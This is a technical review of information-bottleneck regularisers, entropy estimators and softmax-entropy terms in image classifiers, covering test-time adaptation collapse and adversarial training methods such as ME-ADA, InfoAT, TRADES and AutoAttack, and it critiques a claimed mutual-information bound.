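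Qin and colleagues also narrow the hidden layer, which they describe as an explicit way to compress the representation. They report that the detector generalises well across image generators, but this does not show that limiting information causes the generalisation.

### Simple penalties under fixed noise

Fixing the noise makes h(Z|X) constant and removes the need for a reference distribution. In *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) compare competing bottleneck objectives and develop surrogates that need no density estimation. They use these surrogates to train ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

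The fixed-noise identity shows how a variance can serve as such a surrogate. Let each unit output fᵢ(X) plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Bounding h(Z) by the entropy of independent normal units with the same variances gives

I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(N) ≤ Σ ½ log( 1 + Var(fᵢ)/σ² ).

In nats, ln(1 + a) is at most a, and the variance of fᵢ is at most the average of its square. This gives a simpler and looser bound,

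I(X;Z) ≤ Σ E[fᵢ²] / (2σ²).

An ordinary penalty on squared activations is therefore an upper bound on the information if the network adds noise that it cannot change. The next table compares the bounds, in bits, for the unit with noise of 0.5, first with outputs of 1 and −1 and then with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5.

| Quantity | Outputs ±1 | Outputs ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information I(X;Z) | 0.91 | 0.49 |
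| Bound from the variance | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| VIB penalty with a standard normal reference | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Bound from squared activations | 2.89 | 0.72 |

Halving the outputs removes information here because the noise stays the same size.

Using the variance within each class gives a corresponding bound on I(X;Z|Y):

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ Σ E[ ½ log( Var(Zᵢ|Y)/σ² ) ].

If a method like SHADE used the true classes instead of B, fixed noise would thus turn its variance penalty into a proper information penalty. Xia and colleagues' CEM penalty has much the same structure, but it uses clusters instead of classes and a full covariance instead of separate variances, and it adds a term for the information about which cluster an image belongs to.

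### An entropy from a kernel matrix

Yu and colleagues avoid both noise and reference distributions by computing an entropy from the similarities between the examples in a batch. For n examples they fill an n × n matrix with

K_ij = exp( −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2σ²) ),

where σ now stands for the width of the kernel instead of the size of the noise. An entry is 1 if two representations are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Dividing K by n gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues λᵢ are non-negative and sum to one, like probabilities. The matrix-based Rényi entropy is

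H_α(A) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ λᵢ^α,

where α is a positive number other than 1. Rényi entropy is a family of measures that approaches Shannon's entropy as α approaches 1.

To get an information term, they compute a matrix A for the inputs and a matrix B for the representations. Multiplying these entry by entry and rescaling the result gives the matrix for the joint entropy H_α(A,B), and

I_α = H_α(A) + H_α(B) − H_α(A,B).

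For the four images and two codes, with all distinct points far apart, the three entropies are 2, 1 and 2 bits, so I_α is 1 bit, the same as the Shannon information. If the two codes move closer until their similarity is 0.5, and the width σ stays the same, I_α with α = 2 falls to 0.68 bits, even though the codes are still different and the Shannon information is still 1 bit.

I_α therefore depends on how well the representations separate the examples at the resolution of the kernel. Yu and colleagues set σ to the average distance between an example and its ten nearest neighbours, so rescaling a whole layer doesn't change I_α. This removes one weakness of SHADE. However, I_α can't exceed log₂ n for a batch of n examples, or 6.64 bits for their batches of 100, even when the network has no noise and its Shannon information is infinite.

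If the kernel treats all the inputs in a batch as completely distinct, H_α(A) and H_α(A,B) both equal log₂ n and cancel. The information term is then H_α(B), the entropy of the representation.

When they added I_α to the cross-entropy, the test error on MNIST was 1.13%, against 1.17% for VIB and 1.38% for an unregularised network. The difference from VIB is four images out of 10,000. It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Its coefficient was one millionth, so it added at most 0.0000066 to the loss, which matters only if the cross-entropy becomes similarly small.

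On CIFAR-10, their error was 5.66%. Two methods that need much less computation and only discourage overconfident class probabilities had errors of 5.75% and 5.78%. The unregularised network's error was 7.36%, so most of the improvement is available without estimating the information in the hidden layer.

Yu and colleagues also report that their network was slightly more robust than VIB on MNIST and much more robust on CIFAR-10. They tested only the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, so the comparison may not hold under a stronger attack such as PGD.

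### Raising information by penalising an entropy

An entropy can also help in some methods that aim to make the representation carry more information. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an input as a noisy code Z and trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from Z. Its loss includes the same kind of divergence from a reference distribution as VIB's. Sometimes the encoder reduces this divergence to zero by giving every input the reference distribution, so Z carries no information about the input. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

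Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2019), in *MIM*, propose an alternative, the Mutual Information Machine, which penalises the joint entropy of input and code:

H(X,Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − I(X;Z) = H(X) + H(Z|X).

When the inputs come from the data, H(X) is fixed, so lowering the joint entropy H(X,Z) means lowering H(Z|X), the noise in the code. The VAE loss contains the joint entropy with a minus sign, so minimising that term increases the noise. Adding H(X,Z) to the loss with equal weight cancels the term.

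They tested this on two-dimensional points drawn from five clusters, using a two-dimensional code. They ran each setting ten times with networks of different sizes. Adding the joint entropy to the VAE loss raised the information, lowered the reconstruction error and prevented collapse. Subtracting a joint entropy from the loss of their own method reduced the information almost to zero and made reconstruction poor. They concede that the altered losses no longer describe a valid probabilistic model, but the experiment shows the entropy term's effect in a case small enough to estimate the information.

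This penalty lowers H(Z|X), which adds information about the input if H(Z) stays fixed. SHADE's penalty has the opposite effect because it lowers H(Z|Y), which removes information if the noise stays fixed. If a network halves both its signal and its noise, H(Z|X) falls by 1 bit per unit without any gain in information. The reference distribution in Livne and colleagues' method discourages this by fixing a preferred scale for the code.

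For images, they could not estimate the information reliably and used other measures. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier did better on their codes than on VAE codes in seven of eight comparisons, reaching 97% accuracy instead of 92% on MNIST, for example. However, their method fit the data less well. In the same MNIST comparison, its average negative log-likelihood was 126.9 nats, compared with 80.5 for the VAE (lower is better). A more flexible reference distribution narrowed the gap, with 82.7 nats for their method and 79.7 for the VAE.

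### Stretching and folding

Self-supervised methods more often raise the entropy of the representation itself, without adding noise. Mikulasch and Zenke explain in 2026 when this preserves information. For an encoder f that is invertible on separate pieces of its input, they use the identity

h(f(X)) = h(X) + E[ ½ log |J Jᵀ| ] − H(X|f(X)),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The middle term measures how much the encoder stretches the data. The last term, the folding entropy, is the uncertainty about which of several inputs produced the same output. If stretching has a fixed limit, an encoder that folds the data cannot reach the highest possible entropy, so maximising entropy discourages folding.

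Without such a limit, an encoder that loses entropy by folding its input can regain it by stretching its output. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, with an entropy of 1 bit. The encoder |x| folds the interval in half and loses the sign, so its output has an entropy of 0. The encoder 4|x| also loses the sign, but its output is uniform between 0 and 4 and has an entropy of 2 bits. Ranking by entropy alone would therefore place 4|x| above the encoder that copies x and loses nothing.

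In the methods that Mikulasch and Zenke study, the limit usually comes from the other part of the objective, which favours representations that are probable under a chosen model. They warn that the encoder may still fold the data if the model allows extreme stretching or has too narrow a distribution, or if the entropy estimate is inaccurate. In a two-dimensional simulation, an encoder that folded its inputs at the start of training had stopped doing so by the end.

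Their framework includes two established methods, SimCLR and VICReg, which differ in how they estimate entropy. SimCLR uses distances between examples, while VICReg approximately raises the log-determinant of the covariance, which is the entropy of a normal distribution up to a constant. The log-determinant gives an upper bound on the entropy, so raising it does not guarantee that the entropy rises. For example, if half the images shared the output 1 and the other half shared the output −1, the variance would be 1 even though the outputs took only two values.

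This estimator nevertheless gave the best results in the main comparison on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. With unrestricted representations and no added information term, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 69.5%, compared with 65.3% for the distance-based estimator and 65.6% for one based on nearest neighbours. Good accuracy therefore does not show that a method estimated the entropy well or preserved the most information. Mikulasch and Zenke regard developing better entropy estimators as one of the most pressing problems in the field.

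### Information or spread

One way to test whether a penalty controls information is to reduce the noise in a layer while leaving its average outputs unchanged. For continuous inputs, the information usually grows without limit as the noise vanishes, and so do the VIB and CEB penalties, because both contain −h(Z|X). Kirsch and colleagues' approach and CEM fix the noise, which rules out this change.

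The other penalties barely change. SHADE's variance falls slightly because there is less noise to add to it. The squared distance that Qin and colleagues use stays the same, and the kernel-based information never exceeds log₂ n. These methods can still make a classifier more accurate by drawing images of the same class together, but none of them can guarantee that a representation conceals its input.

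The guarantees of the noisy methods apply only to the noisy representation, so they no longer hold if a trained VIB network passes the mean of its distribution to the next layer instead of a random sample.

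## Does the entropy of a softmax output bound the mutual information?

The entropy of a hidden layer is hard to estimate, but computing the entropy of a softmax output takes one line of code. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes this entropy as a lower bound on I(X;Z). Its method, ME-ADA, perturbs training images to raise this entropy. *InfoAT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same bound to single images to find those whose representations carry the most information.

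The proof of the bound is correct, but it applies to the entropy of the hard label over the whole dataset. Both papers then compute the per-example softmax entropy, which is not a lower bound on I(X;Z). If the overall mix of predicted classes stays the same, each bit added to the average softmax entropy reduces the output's information about the input by one bit.

### The proof for the hard label

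Zhao and colleagues state the proposition for a network with fixed weights and no noise:

I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X) = H(Ŷ).

The inequality is the data processing inequality, and the first equality is the definition of mutual information. The second equality holds because the network always gives the same image the same hard label, so H(Ŷ|X) is zero.

H(Ŷ) depends only on how many images receive each label. If a network assigns a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images to each class, H(Ŷ) is 3.32 bits, whether the winning class has a probability of 51% or 99.9% and whether or not the labels are right. A network that swaps the cat and dog labels but is otherwise correct has the same H(Ŷ) as one that makes no mistakes.

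This makes H(Ŷ) awkward to optimise. A small change to a pixel or a weight usually leaves every hard label unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training needs a smoother quantity, and the softmax probabilities are the obvious candidate.

### The switch to the softmax entropy

For an image x with class probabilities p₁(x), …, p_K(x), Zhao and colleagues compute

h(x) = Σ p_k(x) log (1/p_k(x)),

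average this over the N training images, and treat the result as an estimate of H(Ŷ). But h(x) is the entropy of the sampled label Ỹ for that image, so its average is the conditional entropy H(Ỹ|X).

The proof removed the conditional entropy by setting it to zero, and the computation then uses a conditional entropy as the entire bound. For the sampled label, the correct version is

I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Ỹ) = H(Ỹ) − H(Ỹ|X),

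where the average softmax entropy has a minus sign. Using the same label throughout does not rescue the computed bound. The hard label gives all the probability to one class, so h(x) would be zero for every image. With the sampled label, the conditional entropy is not zero and has to stay in the formula.

Four networks show how the quantities vary. Each receives the four equally likely images from the earlier examples, two of cats and two of dogs. All values are in bits.

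| Output of the network | Average softmax entropy | Entropy of the sampled label | Information in the sampled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the correct class | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% for the correct class | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 50–50 for every image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% "cat" for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three networks, the average softmax entropy rises from 0 to 1 while the information falls from 1 to 0. Reversing the sign would not make the entropy a measure of information, because the first and last networks have the same average softmax entropy but differ by one bit of information.

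The table does not directly test the bound on I(X;Z), because the hidden layer Z may hold more information than the output does. If a network gives all four images the same hidden representation and then outputs 50–50, I(X;Z) is 0, but the supposed lower bound is 1 bit. With ten classes and uniform outputs, the bound would be 3.32 bits.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between an entropy H(Y) and its estimate from N examples. For ten classes and 50,000 images, their formula limits the gap to 0.95 bits with 95% confidence. If a network classifies a balanced ten-class dataset with complete certainty, H(Ŷ) is 3.32 bits and the average softmax entropy is zero, and collecting more images does not reduce this difference. The formula suits an estimate based on how often each label occurs. One could also read the proposition as being about the expected softmax entropy, but then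 it only guarantees a good estimate of H(Ỹ|X), which does not bound the mutual information.

### When the inequality holds anyway

In practice, the entropy of the softmax output is usually below I(X;Z). A network without noise rarely maps different inputs to exactly the same representation, so I(X;Z) usually stays at log₂ N for N training images, which is 15.6 bits for CIFAR-10. The entropy of ten class probabilities is at most 3.32 bits.

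However, any other number between 0 and 3.32, even one chosen at random, would also satisfy the inequality. Raising the softmax entropy cannot raise I(X;Z), which is already at its maximum. The softmax entropy also cannot be used to tell which images carry more information, because each representation identifies one of N equally likely images, which takes log₂ N bits regardless of how confident the class prediction is.

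ME-ADA adds a perturbed copy of every training image to the dataset. If all the copies are distinct and keep distinct representations, the first round raises I(X;Z) by 1 bit, from log₂ N to log₂ 2N. It would rise by the same amount without the entropy term.

### Nearly deterministic networks

Zhao and colleagues extend their proposition to networks with some randomness, such as dropout. They adapt a theorem by Kolchinsky and colleagues about labels that are almost a function of the image. Suppose the joint probabilities of images and labels differ from those of a deterministic network by at most ε in total. Then, for K classes and ε up to 1/2,

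H(Y|X) ≤ −ε log (ε/K³).

With ten classes and ε = 0.01, the conditional entropy is at most 0.17 bits. The label's entropy over the dataset therefore overstates the information in the label by at most that amount, so the original argument still holds approximately.

But if the label comes from the softmax probabilities, this conditional entropy is the average softmax entropy. The corollary therefore caps the quantity that ME-ADA maximises at 0.17 bits, out of a possible 3.32. If the average softmax entropy is large, the outputs are not close to deterministic and the corollary does not apply. For the network with 90–10 outputs, ε is 0.2 and the formula gives a limit of 1.06 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for two classes.

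A Bayesian version of ME-ADA draws the network's weights at random and averages the softmax entropy over the draws. This average is also a conditional entropy, given both the image and the weights, so it has the same problem.

The paper's theory drew criticism before publication. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), all the reviewers found the experiments strong but agreed that the theoretical part was not significantly novel and needed rewriting. A separate NeurIPS review (2020) calls some of the claims about efficiency and proof "ungrounded". The meta-review does not mention the change from one entropy to another. The objection to that change follows from the definitions of the two entropies and does not affect the method's measured accuracy.

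### The bound for a single image

Xu and colleagues write the proposition for one image xᵢ and its representation zᵢ:

I(xᵢ;zᵢ) ≥ I(xᵢ;ỹᵢ) = H(ỹᵢ) − H(ỹᵢ|xᵢ) = H(ỹᵢ).

They say I(xᵢ;zᵢ) stands for pointwise mutual information, log [p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z))], which averages to I(X;Z) over all pairs. They then replace this quantity with the image's softmax entropy and conclude that an image with high softmax entropy has high mutual information.

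Even a correct lower bound would not justify that conclusion. If two images have lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 bits, the first may still carry 5 bits and the second 2.

A correct version of the bound exists for the hard label when the network has no noise and its representations are discrete. The pointwise information in the label is then log (1/p(ŷ)), where p(ŷ) is the share of images that receive that label, and the representation carries at least this much. An image's representation therefore carries at least 3.32 bits if its predicted class receives a tenth of all predictions, and at least 4.32 bits if that class receives a twentieth. The bound depends on how common the predicted class is, not on the network's confidence in the particular image.

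For the softmax probabilities, one can split I(X;Ỹ) into contributions from single images. If p̄ is the average prediction over the dataset, then

I(X;Ỹ) = average of D( p(x) ‖ p̄ ).

The divergence is large when the prediction for an image differs strongly from the average prediction. If the average is uniform over K classes, as one would expect from an accurate network on a balanced dataset, each contribution is

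D( p(x) ‖ p̄ ) = log K − h(x).

If the network's predictions average out to a uniform distribution over classes, an image's contribution to the mutual information falls by exactly as much as its softmax entropy rises. With ten classes, an image that the network classifies with certainty contributes 3.32 bits, one that it splits evenly between two classes contributes 2.32 bits, and one that it gives ten equal probabilities contributes nothing.

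If the average prediction is not uniform, an image's softmax entropy and its contribution to the mutual information can sometimes rise together. Suppose the average prediction is 90% cat and 10% dog. An image with a 90–10 prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits and contributes nothing, because its prediction matches the average. An image with a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and contributes 0.74 bits. But the mutual information can also be split so that each image contributes H(Ỹ) − h(x). This contribution also averages to I(X;Ỹ), and it falls as the softmax entropy rises, whatever the average prediction is.

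Xu and colleagues support their claim with an observation from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Images with higher "mutual information" were more likely to fall to a ten-step PGD attack, and needed smaller perturbations. They attribute this to redundant and fragile features in the representation. They reject the neural estimator MINE for this purpose because it works on groups of images, and the only measure they offer for single images is the softmax entropy, so the plotted values are presumably softmax entropies.

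On that reading, distance to the decision boundary explains the result more simply. In a linear classifier with two classes, entropy is highest on the boundary and falls as the input moves away from it, while the perturbation needed to change the label grows. Deep networks are not linear, but high entropy is still a sign that another class is almost as probable as the predicted one. Softmax entropy may therefore be a good way to find vulnerable images, without measuring how much information the representation retains.

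### Measuring the information in the output

The information in the sampled label is easy to compute correctly. In 1991, Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, derived it directly from the outputs of a classifier. One averages the class probabilities over the data and takes the entropy of the average, then subtracts the average of the separate entropies:

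I(X;Ỹ) = H(p̄) − average of h(x).

For the 90–10 network, this gives the 0.53 bits in the table. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The gradient of the mutual information favours the classes to which the network gives a higher probability for this image than it does on average over the training images. Bridle and colleagues need one pass through the training data to compute that average before the pass that adjusts the weights.

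*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* favours expressing mutual information as a difference of entropies. Its warning about bounding the two entropies separately does not apply here, because the network outputs the exact probabilities for each image. The only approximation is averaging over a sample of images.

That approximation matters if the sample is a small batch. Like the kernel-based estimate, the estimate from a batch of B images cannot exceed log₂ B bits. With 1,000 classes, the true value may approach 10 bits, but the estimate from a batch of 64 images is at most 6 bits.

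I(X;Ỹ) is a valid lower bound on I(X;Z), but it is not always better than H(Ŷ). In the 90–10 network, the hard label Ŷ carries more information than the sampled label Ỹ. If a network instead labels every image "cat", with a probability of 99% for half of them and 51% for the rest, the hard label carries no information and the sampled label carries 0.27 bits. Like the softmax entropy, either bound can change while I(X;Z) stays the same.

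By the formula, a method that raises the average softmax entropy of perturbed images reduces the information that the sampled label carries about them, unless the mix of predicted classes also becomes more even. This reduction at the output is the opposite of the intended result.

### Why both halves are necessary

Bridle and colleagues call the two halves "fair" and "firm". Outputs are fair if the classes receive equal shares of the data, and firm if each prediction is close to certain. They note that either is easy to achieve alone. A network that outputs 50–50 for every image is fair, and a network that always outputs "cat" with certainty is firm, but neither output carries any information about the image.

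Even maximising the full mutual information, the difference between the two entropies, does not ensure useful classes. Any labelling that assigns each input to one class with certainty and divides the data evenly among the classes reaches the maximum, including one that mixes cats and dogs in every class. Bridle and colleagues trained a ten-class network without labels on 30 points from a single round cloud. The network divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points, although the data contained no clusters.

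*Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) adds a penalty on complex decision boundaries. Its method, RIM, also works without labels. On a simple dataset with three clusters, lowering the average softmax entropy alone removed decision boundaries and left some classes empty. Maximising the difference between the entropy of the average output and the average entropy, without the penalty, split the clusters. With the penalty included, RIM began with 50 classes and ended with the correct three. On 1,400 photographs of faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and T-shirts, its groups matched the true categories best when it found four.

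The fairness term assumes that the classes are equally common. Gomes and colleagues point out that H(p̄) equals log K minus the divergence of p̄ from the uniform distribution, so one can replace the uniform distribution with the class proportions one expects.

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) measured the effect of each half on image classifiers. Its method, SHOT, adapts a trained network to a new kind of image without labels for the new images or access to the original training data. It keeps the last layer fixed and trains the earlier layers to make each prediction certain and the average prediction even across classes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three collections. Office and Office-Home contain everyday objects in different styles of image. In VisDA-C, a network trained on computer-generated objects must recognise photographs.

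| Training on the new images | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Lower average softmax entropy | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| The same, with higher entropy of the average | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |

Lowering the softmax entropy alone improved accuracy on two datasets but reduced it by 4.7 points on Office-Home, which has 65 classes. Adding the second term improved accuracy on all three, by up to 17.1 points.

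More information in the output still doesn't mean the labels are correct. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes, for which the network outputs 40% for the first class and 30% for the second. Making this prediction certain may only make the network more confident in the wrong class. They therefore add provisional labels based on how the new images cluster, which raises the three accuracies to 88.6%, 71.8% and 82.9%.

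### Collapse at test time

Some methods lower the softmax entropy alone while a network is in use. In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts itself as it receives images unlike its training data, such as scans from another hospital. These images are unlabelled, but the softmax entropy can be computed without labels. *Tent* (2020), which popularised this approach, adjusts only a few parameters that rescale and shift the activations. *Tent* notes that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most probable class.

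The objective also has a trivial solution for a batch of images. Han, Na and Hwang (2025) explain in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* that the objective is at its minimum when the network gives every image the same class with certainty, as the fourth network in the earlier table does. Researchers call this failure model collapse.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) compares the classes that networks predicted before and after adaptation. One of the networks detects tumours in tissue images and was trained on images from a single hospital. Another classifies photographs into 1,000 categories.

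| New images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

For hospital 4, H(Ŷ) calculated from the predicted shares rises from 0.95 bits before adaptation to 1.00 afterwards. For hospital 5, it falls from 0.61 bits to zero. The same objective therefore slightly increased the information in the hard label for hospital 4 and removed all of it for hospital 5.

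Nielen and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that exists before adaptation starts. The new images shift the features, so many tumour images fall on the "normal" side of a decision boundary that does not move. Lowering the entropy makes the predictions on that side more confident. Nearby images receive similar gradients, so more tumour images cross the boundary, and the next update starts from a stronger bias. To counter this, they weight each image in inverse proportion to how often the network predicts its class. They report that this prevented collapse in tests on medical images and corrupted photographs, which supports their explanation, though other causes may contribute.

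Collapse also seems to depend on the quality of the starting network. *ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that it is particularly severe with weaker networks, whose entropy gradients are less reliable. A low learning rate can prevent collapse, but Han and colleagues argue that it also limits how well the network adapts. In their test on a sequence of 15 image corruptions, Tent reduced the average error from 55.8% to 51.0%, while their method, which does not rely on entropy alone, reduced it to 39.2%.

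Entropy minimisation can improve accuracy at first and still make it collapse later. *RDumb* (2023) gives the example of a linear classifier for two normally distributed classes, which collapses this way under some shifts in the data but stays stable under others. In larger networks, the adaptation weights kept growing, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) detects collapse by tracking a moving average of the softmax entropy. It restores the original parameters when the average drops below a small threshold, because collapsed networks produce very low values. The threshold has to be well below the entropy of a healthy network, since confident and varied predictions also have a low average softmax entropy. The entropy of the average prediction would separate the two cases, because it is high for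 varied predictions and close to zero after a collapse to one class.

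## What does output entropy achieve in adversarial training?

Zhao et al. (ME-ADA) and Xu et al. (InfoAT) both justify an entropy term with a lower bound on I(X;Z) that does not apply to the entropy they compute. The term may still make networks more robust for another reason, and experiments that add, remove or replace it can test this. For ME-ADA, these experiments show clear gains on unfamiliar and corrupted images. InfoAT shows a large gain on CIFAR-10 under a common attack, but under a stronger attack it is barely better than an older method.

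### The entropy term in ME-ADA

ME-ADA prepares a network for images that differ from its training data, such as digits in another style or blurred photographs. It alternates between a search phase and a training phase. During the search the weights stay fixed, and gradient steps change each image x with label y into an image x′ that raises

CE(p(x′), y) + β h(x′) − γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where CE is the cross-entropy, h is the per-example softmax entropy and f is the hidden representation. The last term keeps the new image close to the original in the network's features. Unlike PGD, the search sets no limit on how far a pixel may change. The method then adds the new images to the dataset, and the training phase lowers the cross-entropy on all of them, with ordinary weight decay as the only regulariser.

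The entropy therefore affects which images the network trains on, but it is not part of the loss that updates the weights. The search makes the network less certain about an image, and training on the correct label then makes it more certain again.

In a two-class example without the distance term, suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%. A search that raises only the cross-entropy keeps lowering that probability towards zero, so the image ends up deep inside the wrong class. If the search also raises the entropy, with β = 10 as Zhao and colleagues use for digits, and moves in small steps, it stops when the probability is about 44%. The entropy term therefore favours ambiguous images near the decision boundary. Such images could help training whether or not they carry more information.

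### Accuracy with and without the term

Without the entropy term, ME-ADA reduces to an older method called adversarial data augmentation (ADA), so comparing the two isolates the term's effect. For the digit tests, Zhao and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on four other digit datasets. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the usual test photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

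| Test images | Ordinary training | ADA | ME-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 31.95 | 35.70 | 42.00 |
| MNIST-M | 55.96 | 58.65 | 63.98 |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | 43.85 | 47.18 | 49.80 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 79.92 | 80.40 | 79.10 |
| Average of the four digit sets | 52.92 | 55.48 | 58.72 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 71.0 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, average | 44.4 | 48.6 | 52.3 |

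Over ten runs on the digits, the overall average had a standard deviation of 0.74 points for ADA and 1.12 for ME-ADA, so the 3.24-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The exception is USPS, whose digits look much like those in MNIST. On the corrupted photographs, the term helped all four architectures on both datasets, by 2.4 to 7.1 points. It also raised average accuracy from 69.9% to 72.2% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

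These gains are good evidence that the entropy term is useful, but they do not show why it helps. Adding an entropy with a coefficient of 10 also makes the search stronger relative to the distance term, so the new images may simply lie further from the originals. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of search rounds on the digits but kept γ fixed. Running ADA with a smaller γ would help separate the effect of entropy from that of larger perturbations.

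*EntProp* (2024) also raises softmax entropy to create training images, but makes no claim about mutual information. It selects images the network is already uncertain about and raises their entropy further, on the hypothesis that this moves them well outside the range of normal images.

None of the test sets in the table contains deliberate attacks. A network can perform well under fog and noise and still fail on a small perturbation designed to cause an error, so ME-ADA's results provide little evidence about adversarial robustness in the strict sense.

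### The three terms of InfoAT

InfoAT is a form of adversarial training, with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value. For a clean image x and its perturbed version x′, the loss is

CE(p(x′), y) + λ h(x) ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖² − β h(x′).

- The cross-entropy trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly, as in standard adversarial training.
- The consistency penalty discourages any difference between the class probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. Its weight is the softmax entropy of the clean image.
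- The entropy reward lowers the loss when the prediction for the perturbed image is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues set λ to 2.5 and β to 0.2. They find x′ with ten PGD steps that raise the cross-entropy and the consistency penalty together. This search leaves out the entropy reward, so InfoAT uses the entropy of perturbed images only in the weight update, where ME-ADA does not use it.

For example, suppose the network has two classes and gives the correct one a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on the perturbed version. The clean entropy is 0.325 nats and the squared difference between the outputs is 0.18, so the consistency penalty is 2.5 × 0.325 × 0.18 = 0.15. If the probability falls from 99% to 69%, the squared difference is the same, but the clean entropy is only 0.056 nats and the penalty is 0.03. InfoAT therefore gives more weight to images on which the network is uncertain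 even before an attack. The algorithm as written also differentiates through the weight h(x), so training can lower the penalty by making clean predictions more confident.

Xu and colleagues justify this weighting with their observation about "mutual information" and vulnerable images. That observation probably shows only that uncertain predictions are easier to change, which is still a sensible reason to give such images more weight and does not require the information bottleneck.

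### TRADES, MART and AutoAttack

InfoAT builds on two earlier methods. TRADES adds a consistency penalty to the cross-entropy on clean images:

CE(p(x), y) + c · D( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the search chooses x′ to make D as large as possible. A larger c gives more robustness at the cost of clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026), which still uses TRADES for comparison, follows its designers' recommendation of c = 6 for CIFAR-10. MART multiplies a similar penalty by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image, and uses a strengthened cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

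*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark for the robustness of such networks. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two are versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the last is Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

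The next table shows Xu and colleagues' main results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, as accuracy in per cent. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, here takes the same steps as PGD but increases a different loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
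| Standard adversarial training | 83.56 | 51.47 | 49.54 | 49.51 | 47.25 |
| TRADES | 82.21 | 53.92 | 52.66 | 50.56 | 49.59 |
| MART | 79.24 | 56.01 | 54.79 | 49.76 | 48.45 |
| InfoAT | 83.23 | 57.95 | 56.15 | 51.17 | 49.67 |

InfoAT's lead over TRADES is 4.03 points under 20-step PGD, 3.49 under 100-step PGD, 0.61 under C&W and 0.08 under AutoAttack, or eight images out of 10,000. Xu and colleagues do not report variation between runs, but *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points under AutoAttack across three training runs of TRADES on a similar network. The two methods are therefore about equally robust under AutoAttack, although InfoAT's clean accuracy is 1 point higher.

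On other datasets and with a larger network, InfoAT leads TRADES under AutoAttack by 0.51 to 2.20 points. The largest lead is on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, where MART is only 0.09 points behind InfoAT. InfoAT has the best AutoAttack result in all five comparisons, so it may have a small but real advantage, much smaller than the PGD results suggest.

### Why uncertain outputs can weaken an attack

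InfoAT leads TRADES under 100-step PGD, but most of that lead disappears under 100-step C&W. The two attacks use different losses, which suggests that maximising cross-entropy, as PGD does, is a poor way to attack the InfoAT network.

The reason may lie in how cross-entropy combines the scores of the classes, which are called logits. Its gradient with respect to the image is

Σ p_k · ∇(z_k − z_y), summed over all wrong classes k,

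where z_k is the logit of class k and z_y that of the correct class. An attack only has to raise one wrong logit above the correct one. But if the output is uncertain, the gradient mixes directions towards many classes, and these may partly cancel.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, its nearest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The rival then receives only 22% of the weight in the sum over wrong classes. Multiplying all the logits by 10 does not change the predicted class for any image, so the network is exactly as robust as before, but the rival's share rises to 99.7%. PGD then moves almost directly towards the class that is easiest to reach.

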